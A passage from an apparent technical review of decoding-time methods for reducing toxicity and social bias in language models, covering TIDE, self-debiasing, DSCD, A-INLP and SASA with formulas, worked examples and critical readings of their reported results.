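| Qwen3 4B | 0.341 / 29.5% / 4.28 | 0.275 / 20.2% / 4.41 | 0.144 / 0.3% / 4.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.572 / 61.7% / 3.54 | 0.194 / 9.8% / 5.19 | 0.184 / 6.0% / 5.21 |

The near-zero toxicity probabilities are weaker evidence than they seem, because TIDE continues until the Perspective API returns a score below 0.5, and the evaluation counts scores above 0.5 from the same API. On Detoxify, a different classifier, average maximum toxicity with GPT-2 was 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD, and with Llama it was 0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD. TIDE's scores were clearly lower than RAD's with Gemma and Qwen, but the Qwen comparison used RAD at its weakest setting.

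The comparison omits a simpler method: a developer with access to a toxicity score could draw continuations until one scores below 0.5. This might often fail at temperature 0.1, because the continuations would be nearly identical. It should work well at temperature 1, where TIDE needs many continuations. The researchers generated eight for each evaluation to average out the randomness, or 72 per round. GPT-2 needed 2.2 rounds on average, or about 160 continuations, whereas drawing at random would take two on average if half of a prompt's continuations were toxic.

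At low temperature, each round requires nine continuations, or 17 for Llama. The paper counts each continuation as one forward pass, but TIDE scores complete texts, and generating 20 tokens takes 20 passes. With 3.2 rounds on average, GPT-2 Large makes about 570 passes per prompt. Many of these run in parallel, so the average time was 4.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 for RAD. For Llama, TIDE took 9 seconds and RAD took 1.

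TIDE also does this work when the first continuation isn't toxic. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 mostly harmless prompts, GPT-2 produced toxic text for only 1.4% of them, yet TIDE averaged 1.02 rounds, because the published algorithm always moves the embeddings once before it checks whether it can stop. Checking the first continuation before moving them would avoid most of this computation.

### Transfer, drift and search time

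| | Contrastive prefixes | Opposite Prompt Optimization | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Keys and values in every layer | Two soft prompts | The prompt's embeddings |
| When | Once, beforehand | Once, beforehand | At every request |
| Access for training | Gradients | Gradients | No training |
| Access during use | Keys and values | Input embeddings and logits | Input embeddings and a toxicity score |
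| Extra forward passes | None | One per token | 9 or 17 continuations per round |
| Tested on | GPT-2 Medium | Nine models, 7B to 13B | Four models, 0.8B to 8B |

Learned vectors transfer well between prompts. The contrastive prefixes were learned from comments and worked on unfamiliar prompts, and soft prompts trained on 200 instructions worked on 500 harmful requests from other collections. TIDE doesn't need this transfer because it optimises for each prompt separately. Learned vectors transfer less well between models than triggers do, because a prefix for GPT-2 Medium has the wrong dimensions for most other models. Zhao and colleagues could reuse one model's answers to train soft prompts for another, but each model still needed its own soft prompts. They also left open whether the soft prompts keep working after a model update.

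Drift remains a problem, at least for prefixes. Qian and colleagues trained their sentiment prefixes on film reviews, and when they asked for a negative text beginning "The book", the result soon turned to a film and *The Hobbit*. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) retested contrastive prefixes with a score for unintended changes in other attributes. In the sentiment task, the score was 27.5 for plain GPT-2 and 39.9 with the prefixes, and the paper's own method reduced it only to about 35. In the topic task, the prefixes lowered the score slightly, from 14.5 to 12.4. For TIDE, the only measure of quality is perplexity, which could miss drift because a fluent text can still ignore the prompt.

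Soft prompts take minutes to prepare for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, while a trigger search took one to two hours for far smaller models. TIDE needs no preparation but adds time to every request. At 4.4 seconds per prompt, about 1,600 difficult prompts would take as long as a two-hour search, ignoring differences in hardware.

Sheng and colleagues designed their triggers to even out regard between demographic groups, but none of these three experiments measured differences in regard between groups. The prefixes might reduce these differences if trained on suitable data. To do the same, TIDE would need an objective that compares texts about different groups.

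## Self-debiasing and contrasts within one model

Opposite Prompt Optimization trains a harmful prompt and subtracts its effect from the output. Self-debiasing, introduced in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021), needs no training because its harmful prompt is an ordinary English sentence. At each step, the model runs once on the text so far and once on the same text preceded by a sentence that introduces toxic content. Tokens that become more likely with the added sentence are probably toxic, so the method lowers their probability in the distribution computed without it.

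### Scaling down what the announcement makes likelier

The announcement consists of "The following text contains" and a description of the unwanted attribute, such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". If $x$ is the text so far and $x'$ is the same text after the announcement, the method first computes the difference for each token $w$:

$$\Delta(w)=p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid x')$$

It then sets the new probability to

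$$\tilde p(w)\propto\begin{cases}p(w\mid x) & \text{if }\Delta(w)\ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}\,p(w\mid x) & \text{if }\Delta(w)<0\end{cases}$$

and rescales the results to sum to 1. The constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that after "You are such a", the model gives "moron" a probability of 0.20 and "friend" 0.80, and that the announcement changes both to 0.50. For "moron", $\Delta$ is −0.30. With $\lambda=10$, the factor is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, which reduces 0.20 to 0.01. "Friend" became less likely after the announcement, so it stays at 0.80. After rescaling, "moron" has a probability of about 0.012. Schick and colleagues never let the factor fall below 0.01, because probabilities too small for the computer to store would make perplexity infinite. Even with $\lambda=100$, "moron" would keep a probability of 0.0025.

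The penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. A rare insult that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 becomes ten times as likely, but with $\lambda=10$ it loses only 9% of its probability before rescaling. A harmless word that rises from 0.30 to 0.40 loses 63%. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 cuts the insult's probability by 59% but reduces the harmless word's probability almost to zero. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method often penalizes harmless words.

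To remove several attributes at once, the software uses a separate announcement for each and applies the lowest $\Delta$. Removing six attributes therefore takes seven runs of the model per token, each with its own cache.

Announcing polite text can steer a model towards the subject it is meant to avoid, because people write "The following text is not racist" mainly before a text that someone might take for racist. Language models of the time also handled negation badly. This fits the experiment by Qian and colleagues in which announcing a non-toxic comment made the output more toxic. A polite announcement also shifts the probability of every word, whereas self-debiasing leaves the relative probabilities of all unpenalized tokens unchanged.

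Others have since extended the idea. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) translates the announcements into other languages. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) contrasts a normal prompt with a reversed one in chat models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

### Whether a model can recognise toxic text

Self-debiasing works only if the model links the description to the right words. The researchers tested this with a method they call self-diagnosis. They gave models a text followed by the question "Does the above text contain [attribute]?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the score is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75.

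The test covered six attributes that the Perspective API scores. For each attribute, the researchers selected the 10,000 GPT-2 sentences in RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective rated most likely to have it and the 10,000 rated least likely. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time on average, and the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 agreed 87.3% of the time.

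For toxicity, GPT-2 XL's scores correlated with Perspective's at 0.64, close to the 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues found between human ratings and Perspective. But the two figures come from different samples, and the self-diagnosis test used sentences from the two extremes, which are easier to tell apart than ordinary ones. Removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt also made almost every model much worse at self-diagnosis.

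### Results by attribute

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL and 1,225 prompts from the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Beam search with three beams produced one 20-token continuation per prompt. The table shows the percentage of continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, so these figures aren't comparable with toxicity probabilities based on 25 samples. Perplexity is measured on human-written Wikipedia text.

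| Method | Toxicity | Severe toxicity | Sexually explicit | Threat | Profanity | Identity attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 XL | 61.1 | 51.1 | 36.1 | 16.2 | 53.5 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 45.7 | 35.9 | 28.0 | 11.3 | 39.1 | 13.0 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=50$ | 34.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 29.2 | 9.3 | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=100$ | 29.5 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 24.6 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
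| Word filter | 44.5 | 31.5 | 22.8 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 14.3 | – |
| Word filter + self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 36.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 | 11.7 | 29.0 | 11.3 | – |
| Training on clean text | 51.5 | 42.7 | 30.9 | 12.7 | 44.4 | 14.3 | 18.8 |
| Clean text + self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 40.8 | 30.3 | 24.2 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

A filter with 403 banned words did about as well overall as self-debiasing with $\lambda=10$, but it hardly reduced threats. A threat such as "I'm going to hunt you down!" contains no word that a blocklist would include. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam et al., 2025), a study of how more than 20 models represent toxicity, also found that threats depend on context, while sexually explicit language depends more on single words. Self-debiasing lowered all six attributes by similar proportions, which is its clearest advantage over a word list.

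The comparison with further training is less informative because Schick and colleagues trained on only 10,000 documents, about a fifteenth as many as Gehman and colleagues. The smaller training set may be why training did worse than the word filter this time.

Crowdworkers judged continuations of 100 of the prompts. They labelled 39.0% of plain GPT-2 XL's texts toxic and 19.7% of those with $\lambda=100$, while Perspective labelled 69% and 31% toxic. The crowdworkers found much less toxicity than the classifier did, but the proportional reduction was about the same. They also rated the self-debiased texts slightly more fluent and coherent, although self-debiasing had raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

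Self-debiasing is weakest when the text so far already points strongly towards harm, and on some prompts it fails. One prompt quoted a police report in which a man swears at someone, and GPT-2 XL continued with the same repeated death threat with and without self-debiasing at $\lambda=10$. This is probably because the prompt had already made the threat almost certain, so the announcement could raise its probability only slightly. If the announcement raises the probability of "kill" only from 0.95 to 0.96, for example, the probability after self-debiasing is still about 0.945.

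A separate test used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. An unbiased model would prefer the more stereotypical sentence half the time. With $\lambda=50$ and announcements about discrimination, that share fell in three models that fill in missing words, from 60.5% to 56.8% for BERT-base, from 59.7% to 56.4% for BERT-large and from 65.5% to 58.8% for RoBERTa. For pairs about sexual orientation, it rose in all three models, for example from 67.9% to 77.4% in BERT-base. In one of these pairs, one sentence says that you can't trust gay guys at all, and the other says the same about straight guys. Both sentences discriminate because of sexual orientation, so the announcement doesn't distinguish between them.

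### Contrasting layers instead of prompts

Self-debiasing compares only the final probabilities. In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instead compared the outputs of attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The method runs the model once with a toxic announcement and once with a polite one, records how each head's output differs, and subtracts the difference while running the model on the plain text. With GPT-2 Large, it reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 38.2% to 17.5%, a better result than self-debiasing achieved in the same test.

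DSCD (Detoxification with Self-Constrained Decoding) doesn't use the announcements. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted it from DoLa, a method for reducing factual errors. According to Wang and colleagues, such methods are based on the idea that early layers tend to encode simple information such as parts of speech, while later ones encode more of the meaning. Normally the model computes logits from only the last layer's vector. Applying the same step to an earlier layer's vector gives the next-token distribution the model would have if it stopped there, which engineers call an early exit.

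DSCD works as follows:

1. Run the model on a safe and an unsafe text, and find the layer where their internal vectors are furthest apart. This is the toxic layer, $T$.
2. For each new token, find the layer whose next-token distribution differs most from that of $T$. This is the safety layer, $S$.
3. Find the layer whose distribution differs most from that of the output layer, $E$. This is the hallucination layer, $H$.
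4. Combine the three distributions into one that is meant to predict toxic tokens:

$$q_B=q_H-q_S+q_T$$

5. Discard every token whose probability under $E$ is less than a tenth of the top token's. Give each remaining token the score $\log(q_E/q_B)$ and apply the softmax.

Because the softmax undoes the logarithm, the final probabilities are proportional to $q_E/q_B$. Suppose only two tokens survive the cut after a harmful request:

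| Token | $q_E$ | $q_H$ | $q_S$ | $q_T$ | $q_B$ | $q_E/q_B$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 | 25% |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3 | 75% |

The plain model would have made "Sure" twice as likely as "Sorry", whereas DSCD makes "Sorry" three times as likely as "Sure". But if the safety layer had given "Sorry" a probability of 0.50, $q_B$ would be −0.10, which has no logarithm, and the published equations don't cover this case.

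The selection rules also don't fully justify the names of the layers. The "safety" layer is only the one least like the toxic layer. In Llama 2 and Mistral, the "hallucination" layer was mostly the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed the text. This layer would be expected to differ most from the output, and the difference doesn't show that it contains false information.

The first step needs a safe and an unsafe answer, which a deployed chatbot doesn't have for each new request. Dong and colleagues therefore offer two modes. MODE-1 locates the toxic layer separately for each input. MODE-2 fixes the toxic layer at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 chat, 31 of 32 in Mistral and 27 of 28 in Qwen2, and searches only a few layers for the other two.

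### Safety, fluency and time with DSCD

The main test used SafeEdit, a collection of harmful requests combined with attack prompts. The first figure in each cell below is the share of answers that a RoBERTa classifier labeled safe, averaged over five versions of the test. The second is a fluency score based on short word sequences, where higher is better.

| Model | Plain | MODE-1 | MODE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
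| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 36.0% / 6.85 | 50.9% / 6.37 | 49.7% / 6.42 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 57.5% / 7.33 | 65.9% / 6.87 | 62.1% / 6.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.3% / 7.22 | 51.3% / 6.03 | 48.1% / 6.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 42.1% / 7.82 | 57.9% / 7.49 | 56.3% / 7.00 |

Dong and colleagues claim state-of-the-art fluency for DSCD, but here it lowered fluency in every model. DSCD does compare well with DINM, which edits the weights of the toxic layer. DINM brought Llama 2 chat to 95.2% safe answers but lowered fluency to 5.85. Adding DSCD in MODE-1 raised safety to 98.8% but lowered fluency further, to 5.11.

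The safety gains are also less certain than they appear. Dong and colleagues write that RoBERTa reacts mainly to particular tokens rather than to an answer's meaning, so they also used GPT-4o to judge the answers. With MODE-1, the share GPT-4o rated safe rose from 42.9% to 45.7% for Llama 2 chat and from 36.7% to 41.6% for Qwen2. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 35 or 49 answers per version of the test, so gains this small could be chance. The GPT-4o results for the uncensored Llama are unusable because the scores given for the plain model are identical to those for Llama 2 chat.

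DSCD's results varied on other datasets. It raised Mistral's share of safe answers, as classified by RoBERTa, from 72.6% to 85.9% on HarmfulQA but lowered it from 64.7% to 51.2% on Advbench.

DSCD interfered less with ordinary requests than SafeDecoding, which relies on an extra expert model. PAIR, an automated jailbreak, succeeded 18% of the time against plain Llama 2 chat, 10% with DSCD and 4% with SafeDecoding. The same measure on harmless instructions, presumably the share that the model answered, was 94% for the plain model, 92% with DSCD and 78% with SafeDecoding.

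DSCD should add little computation, since the model calculates the intermediate vectors anyway. Dong and colleagues put the extra time at about 2% for 7-billion-parameter models, but their separate measurements range more widely. MODE-2 took 5% longer than the plain model with Mistral and 16% longer with Qwen2. With the uncensored Llama, it took 14% less time in one table and 6% more in another. These are total times, which also depend on answer length, so they don't measure the time per token.

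### Dependence on what the model represents as harmful

Self-debiasing and DSCD both amplify a distinction that the model already makes. If the model doesn't associate a phrase with harm, announcing harmful text in the prompt won't raise the phrase's probability, and its layers' predictions for that phrase won't differ in a useful way. The smallest GPT-2, which couldn't recognise toxic text at all, would be a poor candidate for self-debiasing.

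The model's associations can also be wrong. If insults in the training data often mention a minority group, announcing toxic text might raise the probability of the group's name from 0.02 to 0.06. Self-debiasing with $\lambda=100$ would then cut the name's probability by 98%, even in a friendly sentence.

It is uncertain whether the layers DSCD uses isolate toxicity. If they do, reversing the signs in $q_B$ should make a model more harmful. On a single prompt that invites a swearword, the reversal made the word more likely, but on SafeEdit it lowered Llama 2 chat's share of safe responses only from 57.5% to 56.5%. Using the hallucination layer alone raised the share from 57.5% to 60.0%, more than a quarter of the gain from the full method.

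The location of the toxic layer raises further doubts. DSCD places it near the top, but when Waldis and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict toxicity scores from each layer's vectors, they found the most information in the lower layers. DSCD may select a late layer because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so differences between any two texts may accumulate with depth. The search for the largest distance would then tend to select a late layer even if both texts were harmless. Dong and colleagues do not report a control that compares two harmless texts.

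The general idea of using a model's own knowledge has better support. Waldis and colleagues found that models which represent the toxicity of their input more strongly write less toxic text, and their interventions suggest that the link is causal. They also found that detoxification with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, prunes these representations considerably. That could make a contrast within the model less effective, although adding DSCD to a DPO-trained Llama still raised the share of outputs that RoBERTa classified as safe from 56.4% to 61.2%.

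Research on factual errors is another reason for caution about layer contrasts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and none gave a meaningful net gain. Its proposed explanation is that intermediate layers don't contain concentrated knowledge of rare facts, so subtracting them mostly adds noise. The same could happen with rare or subtle forms of abuse, but nobody appears to have tested that.

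Even a model that can recognise harm may not correct it when asked. Before training with *Self-Debias* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.5 points on average across tests of bias and reasoning when a prompt told it to correct itself. After training, self-correction improved its scores. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) has the model find and rewrite its own toxic text, then trains it on the pairs with DPO.

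## Projecting out bias and toxicity directions

A developer can use labelled examples to find how a model represents an attribute, rather than contrasting prompts or layers as self-debiasing and DSCD do. A simple classifier can learn to predict gender, for example, from the model's hidden state, the vector from which the last layer computes the logits. As the model generates text, software can then remove the information the classifier relied on. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) did this for gender and religion with A-INLP (autoregressive iterative nullspace projection).

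### Projecting until the classifier fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed the projection for word embeddings. A linear classifier multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a weight vector $w$ and predicts "man" if the result is positive and "woman" if it is negative. The projection subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$P=I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

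For every $h$, $w\cdot Ph=0$, so this classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. The vectors for which it returns zero are its nullspace. Another classifier may still find gender along a different direction, so the procedure trains a new one on the projected states, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. All of this happens before anyone uses the model. During generation, A-INLP applies the combined projection to the hidden state and computes a second next-token distribution from it:

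$$\hat p(x)=\frac{\exp(e_x\cdot Ph)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(e_{x'}\cdot Ph)}$$

where $e_x$ is the embedding of token $x$.

Suppose hidden states had two dimensions and $w$ were (0.8, −0.6). After "The man worked as a", the state is (2, 1), and its dot product with $w$ is 1. After "The woman worked as a", the state is (0.4, 2.2), and the dot product is −1. The projection moves both states to (1.2, 1.6). If the embedding of "doctor" is (1, 0), that of "nurse" is (0, 1), and there are no other tokens, the original model gives "doctor" a probability of 73% for the man and 14% for the woman. After the projection, the probability is 40% for both. This shared value depends on what remains of the state, so it need not be 50%, which is useful if the sentence mentions surgery and "doctor" should stay likely.

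In this example one projection is enough because the two states differ only along $w$, but real states vary in many ways at once. Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten learned directions with ten hand-chosen ones, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". A linear classifier could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy after they removed the hand-chosen directions, but only 54.4% after they removed the learned ones. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network, which isn't limited to straight boundaries, still reached 85.0%.

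Later work suggests most of the rounds are unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds do, and disturbs other relations between words less. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest linear change that hides it. This change makes the average state of the two groups the same, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that with two groups it never removes more than one direction. Liang and colleagues ran 80 rounds for gender with three-class classifiers. Each round can remove up to three directions, so together they could remove as many as 240 of the 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2.

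### How much of the correction to apply

Using the projected distribution alone harms the text, so A-INLP mixes it with the original distribution $p^*$:

$$p(x)=\alpha\,\hat p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p^*(x)$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of "doctor" in the example becomes 57% for the man and 27% for the woman, so the gap halves from 59 percentage points to about 30. If the projection makes two distributions identical, the mixture keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the original difference.

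A developer can fix $\alpha$ or let the software set it at each token. For the second option, Liang and colleagues compiled a list of bias-sensitive words. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", found the main directions in which the embeddings of each pair differ, and selected the words that lie furthest along them. "Captain" and "president" came out as male, "midwife" and "diva" as female. At each step the software looks up which of the model's most probable tokens are on the list and averages their bias scores $q$, weighted by probability:

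$$\alpha_t=\frac{\sum_{x\in V'}p^*(x)\,q(x)}{\sum_{x\in V'}p^*(x)}$$

where $V'$ is the set of listed tokens among the top candidates. If these are "nurse", with a probability of 0.2 and a score of 0.8, and "teacher", with 0.1 and 0.2, $\alpha_t$ is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6.

Liang and colleagues intended $\alpha_t$ to grow with the number of sensitive tokens, but the formula doesn't do this. It divides by the probability of the listed tokens alone, so a very unlikely word can trigger a strong correction. If "nurse" were the only listed token, for example, $\alpha_t$ would be 0.8 whether its probability was 0.2 or 0.001.

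### Results on regard, stereotypes and fluency

The experiments used GPT-2. In the local bias tests, the unmodified model predicted words best but treated groups most differently. Raising $\alpha$ reduced this difference, and in many tests it at first made predictions only slightly worse. The difference was smallest at $\alpha=1$, where the predictions were also worst.

For global bias, Liang and colleagues measured the gap in regard between texts about men and women. The table gives it in percentage points.

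| Prompts | Model | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Plain GPT-2 | 2.6 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Respect | A-INLP | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Occupation | Plain GPT-2 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Occupation | A-INLP | 1.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The gap almost disappeared for the respect prompts and roughly halved for the occupation prompts. But some of the classifier's training data came from the same templates, so the test favoured the method.

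Results were mixed on StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so 50 is ideal. The language score measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to sensible completions than to irrelevant ones. For religion, the stereotype score fell from 58.0 to 50.0, and the language score stayed at about 88.5. For gender, the stereotype score fell only from 62.7 to 60.6, and the language score fell from 93.3 to 91.7.

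Five people also rated texts about religious groups on scales from 1 to 5. Average fairness barely rose, from 3.93 to 4.00, but the difference in fairness between texts about different groups fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The raters saw almost no loss of quality, with clarity going from 4.97 to 4.93 and content from 4.99 to 4.93. However, one published example describes a Jewish person as an "ardent gardener who loved floral essences of fermented soy flavour and alcohol", and later tests found that A-INLP made text less fluent.

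The correction adds little time or memory. It requires a multiplication by a 768 × 768 matrix and a second calculation of the logits, but no second forward pass. A sentence took 1.21 seconds instead of 1.12, and memory use rose by 4%. Preparing the projection took 740 seconds. Liang and colleagues observed that once the method had changed the first sensitive word in a text, the rest was much less biased even without further correction.

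### Damage to text outside the training prompts

Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the projection assumes its training data come from the same distribution as the text it is later applied to. This assumption failed in the A-INLP experiments, where a classifier trained only on short templates was right 91.4% of the time on other templates but 53.6% of the time on sentences from Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews and television dialogue. Adding such sentences and fragments of them to the training data raised the second figure only to 63.7%. Projecting out the direction a classifier learned won't remove gender from sentences where the classifier can't detect it.

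The projection still removes any other information that lies along that direction. Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their training sentences differed only in the group they mentioned. Nearly half of the natural sentences they collected for religion contained the word "church", so a classifier could learn to recognise references to Christians partly from mentions of buildings and services. Removing that direction would then also affect text about architecture.

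Suppose, for example, that after "The soup was too" the logit of "hot" is 4 higher than that of "loud", and that 3 of these 4 points come from the part of the state along $w$. The projection reduces the difference to 1, and the odds of "hot" over "loud" fall from 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Liang and colleagues observed a similar effect with $\alpha=1$, when rare and irrelevant tokens suddenly became probable. They attribute this to GPT-2's logits being so close together that small changes in the hidden state have large effects.

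More rounds of projection worsened both the language score and the stereotype score on the religion part of StereoSet. Without mixing, 15 rounds gave a language score of 86.6 and a stereotype score of 50.2, while 30 rounds gave 82.8 and 55.9. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) reports that generation collapsed when attempts were made to remove bias from hidden layers, and adjusts the logits instead.

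Some information about gender is also necessary. After "The woman lost", the model should give "her" a higher probability than "his". A perfect projection would give each pronoun the same probability whether the sentence is about a man or a woman. The published list of sensitive words includes "he", "his" and "himself", so A-INLP may correct most strongly where the next word should be a pronoun.

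A projection that prevents every linear classifier from detecting gender doesn't guarantee equal word probabilities in sentences about men and women. It equalises the average logits for the two groups, but the softmax isn't linear. Suppose the log-odds of "nurse" against "doctor" are −2 in every sentence about a man, which gives "nurse" a probability of 12%. If the log-odds are −6 in half the sentences about women and 2 in the other half, their average is also −2, but the average probability of "nurse" is 44%.

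### Steering by distance from the toxic side

*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), which also fits a linear classifier to the model's hidden states but keeps the direction the classifier finds and uses it to choose tokens.

The data were two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as non-toxic only if its rating was exactly zero, which left 1.4 million non-toxic and 0.6 million toxic ones. They ran the model on each comment and stored the hidden state at the last token. From the average states $\mu_1$ (non-toxic) and $\mu_2$ (toxic) and the shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they computed the classifier directly:

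$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

This is the best possible classifier if both sets of states follow normal distributions with the same covariance. It splits the space into a toxic and a non-toxic half. The margin of a candidate token $x$ is the distance from the boundary to the state $h_x$ that the model would reach after writing it:

$$m(x)=\frac{w\cdot(h_x-b)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

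A negative margin means that the text so far, including the candidate, falls on the toxic side. A softmax over all the candidates turns the margins into shares $\pi_m(x)$. SASA then looks for the distribution $p$ that solves

$$\max_p\;\sum_x p(x)\,\pi_m(x)-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. The first term rewards large margins, and the second penalises departures from the model's own distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log\frac{p(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\beta\,\pi_m(x)+\text{constant}$, so the solution is

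$$p=\text{softmax}(u+\beta\,\pi_m)$$

where $u$ stands for the logits. Each token gets a bonus of $\beta$ times its share.

Suppose that only "luck" and "die" can follow "I wish you", with probabilities of 70% and 30% and margins of 0.5 and −0.5. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. With $\beta=5$, the bonuses are 3.7 and 1.3, and the probability of "die" falls to 4%. If there were twenty harmless candidates instead of one, each with a margin of 0.5, they would have to split the harmless share, and $\beta$ would have to be about 74 to reduce the odds of "die" against each of them as much. This helps explain why the experiments use $\beta$ values up to 500.

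Ko and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal, but only for this objective, which looks one token ahead. RAD, from the TIDE comparison, uses the same formula but scores tokens with a trained reward model instead of SASA's classifier. Ko and colleagues say that SASA needs no external model, whereas Saglam and Kalogerias class it among methods that need a learned auxiliary component. Both descriptions are defensible, because the classifier is only a vector and an offset but computing it requires a large labelled dataset.

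### SASA compared with RAD and self-debiasing

The tests used RealToxicityPrompts with 25 continuations per prompt. Each cell shows average maximum toxicity, toxicity probability and perplexity, with $\beta=500$ for both methods.

| Model and prompts | Plain | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.327 / 19.1% / 6.6 | 0.114 / 1.2% / 10.1 | 0.083 / 0.8% / 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic | 0.323 / 19.0% / 5.1 | 0.143 / 2.7% / 6.4 | 0.101 / 2.1% / 7.6 |
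| GPT-2 Large, challenging | 0.883 / 97.6% / 6.9 | 0.383 / 34.8% / 10.3 | 0.267 / 23.6% / 15.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, challenging | 0.870 / 97.4% / 5.3 | 0.481 / 49.9% / 7.3 | 0.426 / 44.7% / 7.2 |

SASA has the lowest toxicity in every row, but usually at a higher perplexity, and the same $\beta$ doesn't give SASA and RAD the same strength. At similar perplexity, neither method is consistently better. With GPT-2 Large and non-toxic prompts, RAD had a toxicity of 0.114 at a perplexity of 10.1, while SASA had 0.191 at 10.2. RAD also did better with GPT-2 on the challenging prompts and with Llama 2 on the non-toxic ones. SASA did better with Llama 2 on the challenging prompts, and by a wider margin with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where it scored 0.283 against RAD's 0.408 at a perplexity of 7.4. Ko and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of a model with safety training carry more information about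 toxicity. That is plausible, but the two Llama models also differ in other ways.

A high $\beta$ also concentrates probability on a few tokens, which makes the 25 continuations more alike. Their maximum toxicity can then fall even if the typical continuation is no less toxic.

SASA was clearly better than self-debiasing with GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts. At $\lambda=100$, self-debiasing reached almost the same toxicity, 0.263, but its perplexity was 23.5, compared with 15.4 for SASA. Toxification reversal had beaten self-debiasing in the experiment by Leong and colleagues, but did worse here, with a toxicity of 0.773 and a perplexity of 45.8. Ko and colleagues also list figures for GeDi and PPLM, but copied them from an earlier paper that may have used another version of the Perspective API.

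SASA's advantage over RAD depended on the kind of toxicity. With Llama 2 and the challenging prompts, Perspective's figure for threats fell from 0.308 to 0.099 with RAD and to 0.024 with SASA. The figure for identity attacks fell from 0.249 to 0.044 with RAD and to 0.017 with SASA. For profanity, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.392 with RAD and 0.380 with SASA. Adding a filter with 403 banned words cut SASA's toxicity probability from 44.7% to 8.0% but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

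SASA computes a hidden state for every candidate token, so it considers only the tokens that nucleus sampling keeps. With GPT-2 Large, a run took 2.1 hours for the plain model, 2.9 with SASA and 5.5 with RAD. For Llama 2, the times were 2.9, 3.1 and 5.6 hours. Ko and colleagues had not optimised the code, and RAD in particular could reuse more of its earlier computations.

### Removing a direction or moving along it

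A-INLP and SASA both start from a linear classifier. A-INLP projects out the direction the classifier finds, which can suit gender bias because the goal is often a model that can't distinguish gender. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) explains that projecting out a toxic direction is a bad idea because a model that can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text has no basis for avoiding toxic text, and might even write more of it.

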